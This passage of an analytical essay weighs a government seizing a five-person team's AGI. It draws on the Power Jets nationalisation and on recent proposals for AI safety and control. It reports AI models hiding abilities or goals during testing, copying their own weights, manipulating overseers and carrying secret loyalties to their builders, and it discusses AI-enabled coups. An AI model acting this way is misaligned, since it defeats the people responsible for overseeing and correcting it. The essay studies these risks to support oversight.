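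Some of the smaller shareholders thought the terms were unfair. Hansard records one member of Parliament asking about a shareholder who couldn't vote on the sale because he was a prisoner of the Japanese. Cripps replied, "That is a matter of company law." Two months later, the government told the Lords that the takeover had been amicable. Whittle was then in hospital with nervous exhaustion and stayed there until the end of August.

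### Why the engineers left

At first the state-owned Power Jets could still design engines, build prototypes and make small batches. But private engine makers objected to a government company designing engines for everyone, and by then they could design engines at least as good as its own. In April 1946 the minister of supply, John Wilmot, told the Commons that Power Jets would become a government research laboratory and that industry would make the engines (Hansard, 1946).

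Whittle had resigned that January, and 16 engineers followed him. One of them said the government had ordered them to stop making jet turbines for flight. "We had some very promising designs on the way," he added, in a report that a New Zealand newspaper reprinted as *Jet Engine Experts Resign* (1946). Four more engineers and four draftsmen then left, according to another newspaper story, *More Resignations*. Only two of the 16 planned to stay in the aircraft industry, the same New Zealand paper reported in *Jet Experts Want to See Their Engines Made* (1946). Most of the others were going to develop gas turbines for use on land.

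Wilmot was confident that he could replace Whittle's team. Losing them did Britain less harm than one might expect because many other companies had already learned from the team and improved on its work, as the journalist E. Colston Shepherd pointed out in *Whittle's Team Leave Jet Engine Industry* (1946). Shepherd thought that if Power Jets had stayed private, it would have kept its monopoly, but jet engines would have developed more slowly.

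The government also kept the patents. By the end of 1947 it was earning about £300,000 a year from them through British companies' sales abroad, more than twice what it had paid for Power Jets. In 1951 the United States paid $4 million to use about 200 of the patents.

But owning Power Jets didn't give Britain control of the jet engine. In 1941 Britain had sent one of Whittle's engines to General Electric, and an American plane flew with General Electric's version a year later. After the war Rolls-Royce sold its Nene engine to the Soviet Union, where engineers developed it into the engine of the MiG-15, which American pilots fought over Korea. Both transfers show how quickly competent engineers can build on a working example, but neither was a failure of secrecy, because Britain had approved them.

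### What officials could take from a team of five

Suppose officials have legally taken over the team of five, and its AGI works. The officials now have the office, the server and everything on it.

| What the government takes | What it gains | What may remain elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight H100s | The team can't use them | Millions of similar chips, many of them for rent |
| Model weights | An AGI to study or run | Other copies, which work just as well |
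| Code and training data | A way to check how the team made the model, and to make it again | Backups, and the public software and data the team started from |
| Notes and test results | A record of what failed and why, and perhaps of who else knows | Whatever the team remembers |
| The team's cooperation | Explanations, passwords and help with testing | Friends and former colleagues who know part of the method |

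The chips are the least important thing the government would hold. If Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10²² FLOP is right, anyone who knew the method could train the AGI again on rented H100s for about $35,000. Confiscating the chips would work much better against the laboratory with 4,000 H100s, if its method needs them all, because its staff would struggle to replace them unnoticed.

Taking the weights gives the government a copy, but it can't be sure that it has the only one. Byrnes's AGI would fit on a memory stick. If each of the five had a 10% chance of having kept a private backup, the chance of at least one backup would be

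1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Officials could search homes and online accounts, and check the server's records for large transfers. They could find a copy this way, but they couldn't prove that none exists.

Even if the team handed over every file, its members would remember how the method works. They could skip the ideas that had failed, so building a second AGI would take them far less time than the first. An AI researcher who resigned might need only a rented server to do it. Whittle's engineers also took their knowledge with them, but they couldn't build a jet engine without a factory, special alloys and a place to test it.

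A government therefore has good reason to treat the team well. The Power Jets engineers left because they wanted to build engines and the government told them to stop. Officials who took over an AGI project because it was dangerous would probably give its members the same order. They could also offer the team generous pay and a serious role in testing the system's safety, which would be a small expense compared with the harm if the method spread. After the Power Jets team broke up, a group of its engineers stayed in touch, met at a pub in Lutterworth and named themselves "The Reactionaries". Five resentful AI researchers who stayed in touch could start again, and any one of them could publish the method.

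### Running an AGI that somebody else built

A file of weights does nothing until a computer runs it, so the safest way to hold a seized AGI is switched off and disconnected from any network. If it is already running when officials arrive, they have to decide quickly whether to turn it off. Cutting the power could erase evidence of what the system was doing, but leaving it on gives it more time to act. In either case, it may already have started programs on other computers.

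In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns that a powerful enough model could copy its own weights to other hardware or manipulate its overseers even before its training is finished. She wants one person to be responsible for carrying out orders to pause a system, and wants that person barred from interacting with it. Officials who take over a project could likewise bar anyone who talks to the AGI from deciding whether it stays on.

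Moving the system is also risky, because spies could intercept the weights if they are sent over the internet. Carrying them on an encrypted drive would be safer. Every additional copy needs guarding, and the government can't recall a stolen one.

The hardest decision may be whether to switch the AGI back on. Officials would want to test it first, but a capable model may recognize the test and hide its abilities or goals. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. She concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. A government that followed her rule strictly might own an AGI for years without being allowed to run it.

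The builders may also have secretly trained the AGI to keep serving them. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) of the research group Forethought call this a secret loyalty. The paper mostly concerns the risk from heads of AI companies, but a secret loyalty would also be useful to a small team that expected a takeover. The government would think it controlled the AGI, while the AGI served the team from inside the government.

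Auditors are more likely to find a hidden aim if they can see how the developers trained the model. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model did not. If officials seized the weights but let the developers delete their data and code, they could hardly check the AGI for hidden aims.

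The government might hope that the AGI could replace the engineers who left and explain its own design. The AGI might be very good at this, but the government would then be relying on it for the information needed to decide whether to trust it.

### Safety rules for a state AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how an American government AGI project could be made less dangerous if it happened, without saying whether governments should take over AGI development. She says she has four priorities but gives only three: find out how hard it is to make a very capable AI behave as intended, stay able to abandon the race if that proves too hard, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. She then proposes seven safety features. These assume a large project that trains a series of ever stronger models, so some of them are poorly suited to a finished AGI from a small team.

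| Safety feature | Main proposal | Problem with a finished AGI from a small team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting | Staff report dangerous abilities on a schedule, after large increases in compute and whenever one appears | The abilities may be there on the first day |
| Pauses | Any technical employee can halt training, but longer pauses need senior approval | Training is already over |
| Board | Civilian experts, with legal authority from Congress, approve the riskiest steps | Congress may need months to create it |
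| Auditors and risk monitors | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | The records may be poor and the builders gone |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists track rival countries and plan for crises | A rival using the same method would be hard to see |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with treaties | It might have to cover gaming cards |
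| Plan for automated research | The board limits what AIs may do in AI research and how much they may speed it up | The AGI may understand its design better than the staff do |

The board would vote before the main stage of training, after it, before anyone inside the project used the model, and each time the model gained access to more systems or data. A government that took over a finished AGI would have missed the first two votes. It could still hold the others, which may matter most because they determine what the AGI is allowed to do.

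Hastings-Woodhouse borrows many details from other dangerous fields. Workers on Toyota's production lines can stop the line if they see a fault. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal process in which a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. A Cold War system for urgent intelligence cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. These precedents are encouraging about communicating concerns but less helpful for deciding when to stop, because nuclear engineers know fairly well what a failing reactor looks like and AI researchers don't have comparable knowledge.

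She thinks one advantage of a single government project over competing companies is that it could set one standard for when to pause, without the risk that a less careful company would overtake it. A government that took over a small project would have this advantage only while the method stayed secret. If other people could train the same AGI on eight chips, the government would have competitors again and might not know who they were.

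### Protecting the project from spies

*America's Superintelligence Project* bases its case for a national project mainly on the risk of theft. Jeremie and Edouard Harris (2025), who run the company Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. They conclude that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. A researcher at one company told them that a running joke there was to call it "the leading Chinese AI lab".

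The US government, by contrast, isn't supposed to spy on American companies. Harris and Harris think China may therefore sometimes know more about American AI than Washington does. They fear that China could wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, sabotage the company and finish the work itself. They recommend a new, heavily guarded data center and close cooperation with counterintelligence agencies. They also propose that the project use its AI to disrupt similar projects in rival countries.

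Much of the report's evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and parts of the text are blacked out, so outsiders can't check how thoroughly spies have penetrated each company. But five people in a rented office probably couldn't keep out a determined intelligence service. If a foreign government had already found them, moving their AGI to a guarded site would clearly improve its security.

If no foreign government had found the team, a takeover could make theft of the AGI more likely. At first only five people would know about it. A national project would add guards, auditors, engineers, lawyers and officials, and its new building and unusual hiring could attract attention the team had avoided. An AGI that runs on eight chips doesn't need a huge data center, so officials could keep it in one secure room with a small staff. But a smaller staff would leave fewer people who could notice a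 mistake or an abuse.

### The case against secrecy

The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that the gain in security does not justify this. It predicts that the first AGI will stay secret for months, with only a few dozen people responsible for working out whether it is safe. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. These executives and officials would have a strong motive to believe that everything was fine, since they had approved the work themselves.

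Bringing in the White House might not help. The essay suggests that a company would tell the president early and ask for help with security. The president would then already be part of the project, and might see an employee who later tried to warn the public as a traitor. This problem would be worse after a takeover, because the president would be in charge of the project.

The essay's main historical example is the Manhattan Project. The project hid its work from most of Congress, which was supposed to oversee it, but failed to hide it from Soviet spies. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers publish what their best systems can do and why they consider them safe. It also proposes letting at least 10,000 outside researchers test the systems under close monitoring, while keeping the weights secret.

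This compromise is harder for a small project's AGI. Outside researchers could test it without seeing the method, but if news got out that five people had built it on eight chips, many researchers who had considered the idea hopeless would start looking for the method, and they would know roughly how much hardware to use. A government could publish the AGI's abilities and keep its hardware secret, though the secret might well leak. It could also give full private access to members of Congress from both parties, judges and a varied group of outside experts. That would be less open than the essay proposes, but people outside the project would be judging it.

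### How state control could help someone seize power

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues argue that this check would disappear if AI systems could do all those jobs and obeyed one person. They add that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to plan a coup, break into military systems or develop new weapons without recruiting people who might object.

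By one calculation, the biggest AI company might have hardware that performs 10²³ FLOP per second by 2030. If an AI needed as much computing power as Carlsmith estimates the human brain does, the company could run a workforce of between 1 million and 10 billion copies.

The same arithmetic shows what a takeover would do to a small project. Byrnes's higher figure for an AGI that works at human speed is 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If memory allowed, the team's eight H100s could run

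8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ÷ 10¹⁴ = 32 copies.

A government that moved the AGI to a data center with 100,000 H100s could run 400,000 copies of it. That would give officials a workforce about the size of a large government department, compared with the equivalent of a small company's staff for the five founders. The officials would also already control police forces, intelligence agencies and an army.

Davidson and colleagues recommend against putting all advanced AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other dangers. If a government does it anyway, they want several independent groups to have access to the AI's abilities, and no one person to control enough military AI to stage a coup. They also say the AI should refuse to help anyone break the law or get around the project's security. They want staff to record how people use the AI, and several people to approve the most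 dangerous uses.

Harris and Harris share some of this concern. They want an arrangement like the one for nuclear weapons, so that nobody could use superintelligence alone. But the American nuclear system is designed to carry out a president's order quickly, and the president can give that order without anyone's permission. Davidson and colleagues' rules would have to restrain the president too.

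### When state custody makes people safer

The case for state custody is strongest if the alternative is leaving an AGI with five people whom nobody elected or checked. They could misuse it, lose control of it or have it stolen. Officials have guards, experts and legal duties, and they can call on other countries for help. This argument assumes the government gets every copy, or at least that no one else can use the method soon. It also assumes that officials will be more patient than the founders, which they may not be if they believe a rival country is close behind. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several scientists on the Manhattan Project later thought that mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made the project less careful.

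The opposing case assumes that the government will use the AGI, probably in secret, and that a few officials will decide how. It can hold even if those officials start with good intentions. They might want to protect the country from an attack, then to stop leaks, and then to avoid prosecution for risks they had taken. The case also assumes that courts, legislators and employees would fail to stop them, which is more likely if the AGI does the work that employees used to do.

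The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the government keeps the AGI switched off or runs it. A government that stores the weights offline, keeps the team content and lets independent experts study the files removes most of the immediate danger and gains little new power. If it runs thousands of copies, it takes on the founders' risks on a much larger scale. Harris and Harris want the government to use AGI this way because they think the United States must act before China does. Even a cautious government would find it hard to keep an AGI switched off if it believed a rival was running one.

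Officials could make this temptation easier to resist by encrypting the weights and dividing the key. They could, for example, give one part each to five people chosen by the president, both parties in Congress and the courts, and require any four of them to unlock the system. The president then couldn't start it alone, and one missing keyholder couldn't block its use. Encryption would protect only the government's copy, so it would have to be in place before anyone made another. It also wouldn't stop a founder who remembered the method and had $35,000 from building the system again.
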